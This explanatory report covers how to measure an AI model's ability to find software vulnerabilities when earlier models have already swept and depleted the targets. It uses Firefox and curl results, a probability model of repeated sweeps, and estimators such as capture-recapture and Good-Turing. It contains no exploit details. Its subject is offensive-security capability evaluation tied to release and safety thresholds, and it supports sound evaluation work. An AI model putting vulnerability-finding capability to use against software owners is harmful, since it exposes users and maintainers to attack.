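# Comparing a new AI model with earlier ones on targets the earlier models have already worked through

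## What earlier models leave behind and why it matters for measurement

In spring 2026, Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. It also found one confirmed vulnerability in curl, a program that moves data across the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. AI tools had already scanned both programs, and the developers had fixed much of what those tools found, so neither number alone measures how well the model finds vulnerabilities.

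One way to judge how capable a new AI model is, and how dangerous it might be in the wrong hands, is to count the vulnerabilities it finds, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Another is to count the open mathematical problems it solves. Each success leaves fewer targets for the next model, because developers repair the flaws they know about and solved problems are no longer open. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl, and SecurityWeek reported that experts interpreted this result in two ways. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, took it as a sign that Anthropic's claims for the model were marketing, while others credited curl's robust security. The result is consistent with both interpretations, and also with the possibility that earlier scans had already led developers to fix most of what Mythos Preview would have found.

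### A manuscript with 100 mistakes

Suppose a manuscript has 100 spelling mistakes. A proofreader marks 60, and the author corrects them. A second proofreader gets the corrected copy and marks 20. The second marked a third as many mistakes as the first, but this doesn't mean they are a third as good, because they had no chance to find the 60 that were already corrected.

Each mistake is a *target*, meaning one thing a searcher can find or solve. Targets are vulnerabilities in software and open problems in mathematics. The *pool* is all the targets present at a given time, found or not. A *sweep* is one search of the pool by one model with a stated *effort*, meaning the runs, money, time and human help it uses. *Depletion* means that the pool gets smaller and harder as people fix, solve or publish what earlier sweeps found. The *residual set* is what those sweeps leave behind, which here is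 the 40 mistakes in the corrected copy.

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so testers wrap it in a *harness*, software that gives the model tools, divides the work and checks the results. *Contamination* is the presence of a target's solution in a model's training data. A contaminated model has the same advantage as the second proofreader would have after reading the printed, corrected book.

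Depletion starts with a repair, and repairs lag far behind finds. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. As far as Anthropic knew, the rest were still in the code, where the next searcher could run into them again. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November, by the count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, thinks other people found and fixed the flaws while the reports waited. (Anthropic updates the ledger in bulk, so the duplicates need not all date from those eight weeks.)

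Removing duplicate findings can also shrink the pool of flaws that count for a later model. The process in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) includes a step that removes findings matching a known issue. A flaw that one model has already reported then adds nothing to the next model's count, even if nobody has changed the code.

### What counts as one vulnerability

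The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed software flaws, has the closest thing to a standard definition of a vulnerability. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each entry in the catalogue, called a *CVE*, has its own number. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many of them make the software in question. They are supposed to ask whether two flaws can be fixed independently, and to count them as one if the second occurs only when the first does.

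CVEs are a poor unit for counting bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so three CVEs covered 316 bugs in the Firefox 150 release. But Anthropic lists a single finding in the FreeBSD operating system under two CVE numbers. Some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

A *severity rating* grades how much harm a flaw could do. At Mozilla, "high" means ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger the flaw, "moderate" means the victim would also have to take unusual steps, and "low" covers annoyances such as a safe crash. "Critical" is a high-rated flaw that is already public or in use by attackers. Mozilla assigns these ratings from the symptoms of the crash and generally does not build the attack, so a high rating does not prove that an attack would work. The curl project has its own four levels and, as Stenberg (2026) explained, does not believe in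 CVSS, the numerical scoring system common elsewhere.

One batch of reports shows how much the judge matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's automatic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low. They classed another 36 as "just bugs", three as not even bugs, and one as completely wrong. So 91% of the reports pointed to a real defect and 11% to a vulnerability. For its wider programme, Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, based on outside firms' reviews of a different set of findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, so it is much more comparable to the 91% than to the 11%.

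### Three quantities, three decisions

Suppose the second proofreader, given the original manuscript, would have marked the same 20 mistakes plus 55 of the 60 that the first proofreader caught, for a total of 75 out of 100. *Full-pool capability* is the share of the original, unswept pool that a model would find with a stated effort. Here it is 75% for the second proofreader and 60% for the first.

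Suppose the first proofreader now gives the corrected copy another reading of the same length and marks 10 of the remaining 40 mistakes, including 8 of the 20 that the second reader found. The second reader therefore found 12 mistakes that a repeat reading would have missed. These 12 correspond to a new model's *marginal capability*, which is what it finds that the earlier model would not find if run again with the same effort.

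*Residual yield*, the number of targets a model finds in the residual set, is 20 here. The figures 75%, 12 and 20 all describe the same reader, but the residual yield alone is not enough to calculate the other two.

Which measure matters depends on who is using it. A safety threshold set at a fixed level of ability, such as a rule that restrictions begin once a model can find serious flaws in ordinary software, requires a measure of full-pool capability. Attackers choose their own targets, and plenty of software has never had the scrutiny that Firefox and curl get, so a low count of flaws found in a well-scanned program is little evidence that the model would find few in other software.

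Other thresholds concern what a release would add to the tools already available, and applying them requires measuring marginal capability. In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public so that selected organisations could fix their software first. The case for holding it back is strong if the model finds flaws that public models would keep missing, but much weaker if anyone could find the same flaws by running an older model a few more times.

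A maintainer planning repairs needs residual yield and can ignore the other two, because it makes no difference to the planning whether an older model could have found the same bugs. Mozilla says more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox repairs. At curl, eleven bugs from the November batch were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them two weeks later.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

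Comparing the old model's count from its first sweep with the new model's count from a later one makes the new model look weaker than it is, because the easy targets are already gone. Comparing 20 misspellings found in a later proofreading pass with 60 found in the first has the same problem.

Comparing the two models only on the residual set creates the opposite error. That set contains only flaws the old model missed, so the old model scores zero by construction, however good it is. But language models vary from run to run, and a model may miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. Taking the zero at face value treats every find as an advantage of the new model, including those that a second run of the old model would have made.

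For example, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had searched Firefox for vulnerabilities by February 2026, and Mozilla fixed what it found. Mozilla then ran the same model in a new harness and reports that it found "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities". This was not a clean rerun, since the harness had changed, but it would still have been wrong to assume that Opus 4.6 would find nothing in the repaired code.

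Even a measured zero needs careful interpretation. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and submitted 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, all of low severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, scored this as six to zero and took it as support for AISLE's view that specialised systems can outperform those of the frontier labs. Fort works for AISLE, though curl's maintainers, who have no stake in the contest, decided which reports deserved a CVE. The result does show that vulnerabilities can remain after a search finds none, as does Stenberg's later announcement of 22 more for the October release, one of them rated high. It is much weaker evidence for ranking the systems. All three had prompted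 repairs in curl before August, so the score covers only what earlier searches had left behind, and Fort gives no figures for the effort behind each search. On a copy of curl without those repairs, the order might be the same or the reverse.

There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The size of the first depends on how many targets people have fixed and how easy those targets were, while the second depends on how erratic the old model is and how thoroughly it searched the first time.

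### What else changes between sweeps

About ten weeks after Mythos found nothing, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl the 45 reports, and five proved valid. A better model may have found those five, but Stenberg did not think Anthropic had said which model the service uses, and several other things can change between scans.

The harness can change from one model's sweep to the next. Between its sweeps of Firefox, Mozilla built a system that writes and runs test cases to check each suspected bug and discards any it cannot reproduce. Mozilla credits its jump in results to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

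Results also depend on effort, including the effort of the people who check them. By November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities depends partly on how many hours the reviewers had.

The code also changes between tests. Stenberg estimates that developers make about 11 changes to curl on an average day, which comes to roughly 800 between the empty sweep and the November reports. Any of them could have removed a target or added one.

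Standards for what counts as a vulnerability also change. The curl project has been raising its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it can reject a report in autumn that it would have accepted in spring. Stenberg warns readers to keep this in mind when looking at the 11%. The CVE Program introduced revised rules on 25 August 2026 but forbids applying rule changes to existing entries, so older entries remain under the earlier rules.

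Contamination is harder to detect. In the sense used here, it requires the solution to a target to be in the training data, for example in a published advisory or a patch. Stenberg remarks that AI models have trained on curl's code for years, but familiarity with the code is not enough to count as contamination. An undiscovered flaw cannot leak in this way, which Fort rightly counts as an advantage of testing on live software.

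That advantage comes with depletion of the targets. A *frozen snapshot*, a fixed past version of a target collection on which testers can run several models, restores the repaired flaws and keeps new code out. But the fixes for those flaws have been public since they were released, so a newer model is more likely to have trained on them. A *holdout* avoids both problems by keeping some targets away from all models until the test. This requires someone to know about the flaws without disclosing them, which is awkward when people use the software.

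In a *matched comparison*, the old and new models get the same targets, harness and effort. The security company Echo came close to this with three models from different developers, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, using one harness, one version of the code and one validation process. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings in three open-source projects, and that 121 distinct potential issues remained after Echo removed repeats and false alarms. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 in two models' findings, and one in all three.

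In Echo's results, the stronger models missed many of the targets that weaker models found, which would be unlikely if the same targets were hard for every model. This suggests that a pool one model has exhausted may still hold targets that are easy for another, and that a new model can have a large marginal capability without being better overall. The strength of this evidence depends on how much each model varies from run to run, because two runs of the same model would also disagree. Running each model twice and comparing the overlap within models to the overlap between them would separate differences between models from run-to-run variation.

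## A probability model of successive sweeps

The same AI model can report different flaws when it searches the same code twice. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used the small OpenAI model gpt-5-mini to run ten identical scans of a frozen snapshot of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, and the ten scans together reported 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 appeared in only one.

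We can assign each target a probability *p* that one run will find it. An obvious flaw might have a *p* of 0.95 and a subtle one 0.01. Because *p* depends on both the target and the searcher, the same flaw can have a low *p* for one model and a high *p* for another. The same description applies to repeated attempts on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with each attempt counted as a run.

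### Which targets survive

If a run finds a target with chance *p*, it misses it with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.8, one run has a 20% chance of missing the target, and two runs have a 4% chance of both missing it. When *p* is 0.01, those chances are 99% and 98%.

Adding up the survivors gives the number of targets that *n* runs should find in a pool of *S* targets:

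S(n) = S − Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Here pᵢ is the chance for target *i*, and Σ means the sum over all targets. Böhme and Falk used this formula in *Fuzzing* (2020) to study fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it. In their data from almost 300 open-source programs, doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in a fixed time could require doubling the machines again, because the remaining bugs had a very low *p*.

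The formula also gives the mix of targets left after *n* runs. If a share f(p) of the original pool has chance *p*, its share of the survivors is f(p)(1 − p)ⁿ divided by the sum of that expression over all values of *p*. Within a few runs, nearly all the targets with high *p* are gone, while most of those with low *p* remain.

For a single run there is a simple expression for how much harder the pool becomes. Call the average chance in the pool *m* and its variance, a measure of how widely *p* varies between targets, *v*. The run leaves a share 1 − *m* of the targets. The chance that a target survives this run and then falls to the next is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages m(1 − m) − v across the pool. Dividing by the surviving share gives the average chance among the survivors:

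m − v ÷ (1 − m)

If every target were equally hard, *v* would be zero. A sweep would still shrink the pool, but the survivors would be no harder to find than the original pool.

### A pool of 1,000 targets

Suppose a pool has 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard targets. An old model, A, searches it once, and developers fix everything A finds. A new model, B, then searches what is left. The counts below are averages, and a real sweep would give somewhat higher or lower numbers.

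| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that one run of A finds each target | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | |
| Chance that one run of B finds each target | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| A finds in its first sweep | 480 | 60 | 1 | 541 |
| Residual set | 120 | 240 | 99 | 459 |
| B finds in the residual set | 114 | 144 | 10 | 268 |
| A second run of A would find in the residual set | 96 | 48 | 1 | 145 |
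| B's finds that this second run would miss | 23 | 115 | 10 | 148 |
| B would find in the original pool | 570 | 180 | 10 | 760 |

B is better than A at every level of difficulty and would have found 760 targets in the original pool, where A found 541. But B searches only the 459 targets that A left, and it finds 268 of them, which makes it look half as good as A. Even a perfect model would look worse than A by this count, because it could find at most 459.

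A's recorded score on the residual set is zero, but a second run would find about 145 of the 459 targets, or 32%. This is lower than the 54% A found in the original pool. With *m* at 0.541 and *v* at 0.103, the expression above predicts this drop, giving an average chance of 0.316 among the remaining targets.

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. When people select cases for an extreme first result, a second measurement is usually closer to the average. The residual set contains 120 easy targets that A missed through bad luck, and another run would succeed on most of them.

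B finds 268 targets in the residual set, but a second run of A would find 120 of them. B's marginal capability there is therefore 148 targets, just over half of its finds.

The ratio of B's finds to A's also depends on the pool. On the original pool, B finds 760 targets and A finds 541, a ratio of 1.4. On the residual set, B finds 268 and A finds 145 in its second run, a ratio of 1.85. B is 1.19 times as likely as A to find an easy target, 3 times as likely to find a medium one and 10 times as likely to find a hard one. The overall ratio is the average of these three, weighted by how many targets of each kind A finds. Easy targets make up 89% of A's finds in the original pool but only 66% in the residual set, so the targets where B's lead is larger get more weight. On the targets left after ten runs by A, the ratio would be about 3.9, and with enough runs it would approach 10.

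Depletion can also narrow the gap. A model that matched A on medium and hard targets but found 95% of the easy ones would find 1.17 times as many targets as A in the original pool and 1.12 times as many in the residual set.

### Bad luck and permanent misses

This assumes that A gets a fresh chance at each target when it runs again. Suppose instead that A would find the same 541 targets every time and miss the same 459, perhaps because its harness never opens certain files. A second run of A would then find nothing new, and all 268 of B's finds would be marginal. The two sweeps produce the same counts, 541 and 268, in both cases, so we can distinguish the cases only by rerunning A.

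Reruns of real systems show a mixture of failures due to bad luck and failures that persist. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, starting from the patches. One system succeeded on 56, and an identical second run succeeded on 52, including 7 of the 44 that the first run had failed. If all 100 cases had been equally hard, the second run should have recovered about 24 of the 44. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one success, and later attempts added none. So about 8 of the 44 first-run failures were bad luck, and the other 36 seemed permanent, since no repeat succeeded on them.

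Permanent misses can come from the harness. In the Pillow experiment, software that followed fixed rules chose 8,115 places in the code for the language model to judge. The snapshot contained 21 vulnerabilities that other people later disclosed and fixed, but only five were among the chosen places, so rerunning the model could not find the other sixteen. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

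Other data suggest that *p* varies widely. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared what several AI model configurations reported over five identical scans with the findings of the security company Snyk's code analyser. Of 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 came up in all five scans. Of 161 other reports, 80 came up only once and 22 came up every time. Some of these may be false alarms, so they can't show how hard real flaws are to find. The same caution applies to the 243 suspected flaws in Pillow, because nobody confirmed them by running the code.

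Wu and colleagues also compared the disagreement between two models with the disagreement between two runs of the same model, which Echo's three-model test did not do. A single gpt-5-mini run covered 78% of what the much more expensive GPT-5.5 reported, and two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by 79%. Nearly all of the apparent difference between the models was therefore the sort that appears between two runs of the same model. Ten gpt-5-mini runs covered 97% to 99% of the findings of each of three stronger models, missing at most four from any one.

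This is good evidence that a new model's finds can look marginal when they are not, but the setup favoured that result. Every model judged the same preselected places, so a stronger model could not look anywhere new. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. That would make sense if each fuzzer can never find certain bugs that another can, but in the Pillow experiment a low *p* was much more common than a *p* of zero.

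B's marginal capability also depends on how many further runs A gets. A still misses 148 of B's finds after one further run, 106 after two, 57 after five, and 24 after ten. On Pillow, a gpt-5-mini run cost about $161 and a GPT-5.5 run about $900, so the price of one GPT-5.5 run would pay for five gpt-5-mini runs. If A and B had those prices, B's marginal capability would be 148 finds when both models get the same number of new runs and 57 when both get the same budget.

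Another assumption is that *p* stays the same as the pool empties. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that language models report a smaller share of the flaws in a file when the file has more of them. In a file with nine, they typically report three or four. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, found the same tendency in a benchmark of 20,000 files. If this also holds in real code, fixing some of the flaws in a file makes the others easier to find. For example, if A's chance of finding each remaining medium target rose from 0.2 to 0.3, its second run would find 169 targets instead of 145.

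### Estimating the pool from overlaps and declining catches

The pool in this model has 1,000 targets, but people searching real software don't know how many there are. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested that security researchers borrow two methods biologists use to count animals.

In *capture-recapture*, a biologist catches some frogs in a pond, marks them, lets them go and later takes another sample. The share of marked frogs in that sample should equal the share of all frogs that got a mark the first time. If the samples have n₁ and n₂ frogs and m of them are in both, the estimate of the population is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Geer's example has 41 frogs in the first sample, 62 in the second and 6 in both, which gives about 424. (A correction for small samples brings it down to 377.)

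Suppose A and B each search the original pool of 1,000 targets, with no repairs in between. They find 541 and 760 targets, with an overlap of about 492, so the formula gives a pool size of 836. This estimate is too low because both models find the same easy targets. B finds 91% of the targets that A found but only 76% of the whole pool, and the formula uses 91% as B's success rate for the whole pool. Two models with very different strengths would produce the opposite error, since their small overlap would make the pool look larger than it is.

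Repairs also reduce the overlap. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that if people from the first survey avoid the second, the estimate is too high. A repaired flaw can't be found again, so the overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate. A harness that discards known issues, as Mozilla's does, has the same effect even before anyone changes the code. Capture-recapture therefore needs a frozen snapshot of the code and complete lists from both searches.

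One remedy for unequal difficulty, which Geer took from earlier work on design reviews, is to group the faults by difficulty and estimate each group separately. In the example, this gives the correct totals for the easy targets (480 × 570 ÷ 456 = 600) and the medium ones (60 × 180 ÷ 36 = 300). It fails for the hard ones, where A finds one target, B finds ten, and the expected overlap is 0.1 targets. Usually there would be no overlap and so no estimate. Someone would also have to sort the targets by difficulty without relying on which model found them. Item response models, which estimate difficulty and ability together, are an attempt to solve this problem.

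The other method, *removal*, fits repaired software better. The biologist keeps the frogs from the first catch and hunts again for the same length of time. If each hunt takes the same fraction of the frogs present, the drop from the first catch, n₁, to the second, n₂, gives that fraction. The estimated original population is n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂), so catches of 78 and 57 imply about 290 frogs.

For A's catches of 541 and 145, the formula gives 739 targets, a worse estimate than 836. A's second catch is 73% smaller than its first, which under the formula implies that each run catches 73% of the targets still in the pool. The first run actually caught 54%, and the second caught so little partly because the remaining targets were harder.

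Using B's 268 as the second catch gives an estimated pool of 1,072, close to the true size. B's greater skill raises the second catch and the harder targets lower it, and with these numbers the two errors almost cancel. If B had found more than 541, the formula would have given a negative pool size.

The kernel experiment used a known set of 100 flaws, so both estimates can be checked. The two runs of that system reproduced 56 and 52 flaws, with 45 in common, so capture-recapture gives 56 × 52 ÷ 45, or about 65. Removal, which counts only the new flaws in each run (56, then 7), gives 64. Further repeats levelled off at 64, so both methods correctly estimated how many flaws this system could reproduce. But neither estimate accounts for the other 36 flaws in the test.

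More data of the same sort may not help. Suppose the pool has 1,000 hard targets with a *p* of 0.001 instead of 100 with a *p* of 0.01. A would still find about 541 and then 145, although the pool now has 1,900 targets. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, makes the general point that capture-recapture can't determine the size of a population without an assumption that the data can't test.

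Theodoro also measured how misleading the results can be when an assumption fails. The task was to count an AI agent's actions from three incomplete logs, with the true number known. When records went missing at random, the method's 95% interval contained the true number in about 95% of trials. When Theodoro made losses a fifth more frequent for the actions that one of the logs could never contain, the interval contained the true number in only 19% of trials. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the estimate alone would have given a reader no reason to doubt it.

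### Good-Turing estimates and their limits

Another approach, the *Good-Turing estimate*, uses the finds that turned up only once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The estimated chance that the next sample contains something new is the number of things seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If a long search keeps producing things that turn up only once, there are probably more left to find.

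Böhme (2018) brought this method to fuzzing in *STADS*. In the main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and each input counted as a sample of one path through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash, so any crash would have to come from a new path, and the chance of a crash on the next input was no higher than the chance of a new path.

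A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of paths by adding roughly f₁² ÷ 2f₂ to the number seen so far, where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The formula was useful for deciding whether to continue, but its 12-hour estimate was too high and its 24-hour estimate too low.

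Good-Turing estimates suit fuzzing much better than AI sweeps because fuzzing produces millions of samples. Suppose A runs twice on the original pool without repairs. It finds about 290 targets exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 290 ÷ 2, or 145 new targets in the next run. A third run would actually find 59. The estimate is too high because it describes the run that has just finished, which hardly matters after 60 million inputs but matters a lot after two sweeps. After ten runs, the estimate is 9.0 and the actual number is 7.3.

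Even ten runs would find only 877 of the 1,000 targets, and Chao2, the version of the formula for repeated searches, would estimate a total of about 917. Most of the shortfall is hard targets, few of which A has found. Wu and colleagues applied Chao2 to their ten Pillow scans and estimated a total of about 302 findings, of which the scans had produced 243. They describe the 302 as what their rules and harness could reach, not as an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

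The same limit applies to fuzzing. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate. A low Good-Turing estimate from an old model therefore justifies no longer running that model, but it is no reason to expect that a new one will find nothing.

Good-Turing also assumes that samples are independent and that the searcher doesn't learn. Many fuzzers do learn, by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates are much too low for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the search goes on. An AI agent that reads its own earlier notes or bug reports might improve in the same way.

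Discoveries that come in groups cause an error in the other direction. One input can reach a whole region of code for the first time and add a thousand new items at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore count the samples that contain an item seen only once, rather than the items themselves. Across eight programs, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth for fuzzers that don't learn.

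AI findings come in groups as well. gpt-5-mini judged places in Pillow in 1,345 batches, and the places where it gave conflicting verdicts were concentrated in 153 of those batches. When it changed its verdict on one place, it tended to change its verdict on others in the same batch. Ten extra finds from a new model could therefore come from one or two lucky decisions.

### Growth models and emptier seas

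Software engineers have estimated the number of undiscovered bugs since the 1970s with *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to the failures seen during testing and extend it. The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove each one immediately without adding new ones. In the Goel-Okumoto model of 1979, the expected number of failures seen by testing time *t* is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where *a* is the number of faults and *b* is the rate at which testing reveals each one.

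Fitting the Goel-Okumoto curve to A's 541 and 145 finds gives an estimated total, *a*, of 739 faults. This matches the removal estimate because both methods assume that all faults are equally easy to find. The curve predicts that 53 faults remain in the program after A's second run, but the actual number is 314.

The Musa-Okumoto model of 1984 instead assumes that testing finds the easier faults first. The total number of faults found grows with the logarithm of testing time, so finding each additional fault takes a fixed multiple of the testing time already spent. This is close to the pattern Böhme and Falk found.

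All three assume that the tester stays the same. If B replaces A for the third run, it finds 148 targets instead of the 59 that A would have found. Under a model that doesn't allow for a better tester, the jump can only mean that the program has more faults than it seemed to.

Fisheries scientists model this problem by treating *catch per unit of effort*, such as tonnes of fish per day at sea, as catchability times abundance. Abundance is the number of fish, and *catchability* is the share of them that one unit of effort catches. A fleet that buys better nets can still catch less than before if there are fewer fish.

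In the example, B's catch is 0.495 times A's, which is the product of three factors. The first is 1.405, because B would find 1.405 times as many targets as A in the original pool. The second is 0.459, the fraction of targets that are left. The third is 0.768, because the remaining targets are harder and B finds 58% of them instead of 76%. A published count gives only the product, so readers can't work out the first factor, which measures the new model, without information about the other two.

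New code adds targets, as breeding adds fish. If developers introduce 100 flaws between the sweeps, with the same mix of difficulties as the original flaws, B finds 76 of them and its count rises from 268 to 344. The methods above, in their basic form, don't allow for added targets.

### What a sweep has to record

To estimate marginal capability, testers need a matched comparison, so they have to run the old model again when the new one arrives. They also have to record which targets each run found, because marginal capability can't be calculated from the counts alone. B's marginal capability is 148, but subtracting A's 145 from B's 268 gives only 123, because A's second run includes 25 targets that B misses.

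*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) uses a table with a row for each item and a column for each period of searching. Each cell is 1 if the search reached the item in that period and 0 otherwise. Testers could record AI sweeps in the same format, with targets as rows and runs as columns. If they fill in the table before removing duplicates and known issues, it will contain everything needed for capture-recapture, Good-Turing and Chao2.

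Bug reports have no exact identifiers, and two models may describe one flaw as if it were two, so matching reports needs care. In one of Theodoro's test environments, the 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when the method matched them by what the action did. The log should therefore state the matching rule and keep the original reports, so that others can apply a different rule.

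Each column also needs to list the model and harness versions, the tokens or money spent, and the hours people spent checking the results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the old model got a fair second chance or how many cheaper runs the new model's budget would have bought.

Both models need several runs, especially on software with few flaws left. If finds are independent, a model that averages three per sweep will find nothing in about one sweep in twenty, and a model that averages one will find nothing in more than a third of its sweeps. A single empty sweep of a program like curl is therefore compatible with either average.

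## Historical records on whether vulnerabilities run out

Depletion can distort a comparison between models only if repairs remove a noticeable share of the flaws. Fixing 300 flaws in a program that has 500 leaves the next model a much smaller and harder set, but if the program has 50,000, the test is almost unchanged. Nobody can count the flaws in real software directly, so the evidence has to come from records of what people found and when.

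### Four programs with no clear trend

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in a given release as it gets older. Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to follow four releases: Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws, Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51 and FreeBSD 4.0 with 39.

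Neither a straight line nor the exponential curve of the Goel-Okumoto model showed a statistically significant decline in any of the four. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

Rescorla's data leave open whether the pool of vulnerabilities shrinks as flaws are found. The best-fitting curve for Red Hat 7.0 falls by half about every 20 months, but with only 51 flaws, the data are also compatible with no decline. Rescorla then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, knowing that this would exaggerate depletion, and got a half-life of about two and a half years. That was the fastest depletion the data could support, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was none.

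The larger problem is that Rescorla's only measure of how hard people were searching was the number of flaws they found, which was also the quantity under study. If people search twice as hard while the pool of flaws halves, they find roughly as many as before, and the depletion isn't visible in the count.

### OpenBSD's original code

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a different answer from better data. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so Rescorla had to infer it from the versions listed as affected. Ozment and Schechter read the source history of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and dated each flaw by hand. They started with version 2.3, from May 1998, and followed it for seven and a half years.

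During the study, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in version 2.3. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap.

Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. It estimated that the reporting rate fell from one original flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. The percentage is weaker evidence than the fall from 58 to 28, because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit that would give the total number of flaws. Such estimates also depend heavily on the data. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, a year earlier, used a smaller data set and predicted an earlier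 and faster decline.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A fall from 58 to 28 implies a half-life of about three and a half years, which is slower than the fastest depletion consistent with Rescorla's data. Such a slow decline would be very hard to detect in FreeBSD 4.0, with only 39 flaws over about three years.

OpenBSD's developers had carried out a large audit before version 2.2 and fixed many flaws without reporting them. Ozment and Schechter were therefore studying the vulnerabilities left after that audit, and fewer were still being found over time. But they had no record of how many people were searching, so some of the decline could be due to waning interest. They also counted some bundles of related fixes as one vulnerability, which they say may exaggerate how much the supply was depleted.

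The decline applies only to the original code, and later changes introduced the other 53 flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, but did not find that today's developers necessarily write safer code.

### Searchers who move on

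A low vulnerability count can also mean that nobody is looking. The encryption library OpenSSL had contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for a little over two years before two teams found it independently in the spring of 2014. The discovery brought people and attention to the project. By the end of 2016, developers were making three times as many changes a month and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). As far as anyone knows, more searching was enough to find those flaws, without a new kind of searcher.

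Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 Mozilla vulnerability reports and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may produce more fixes, or more flaws may draw in more people.

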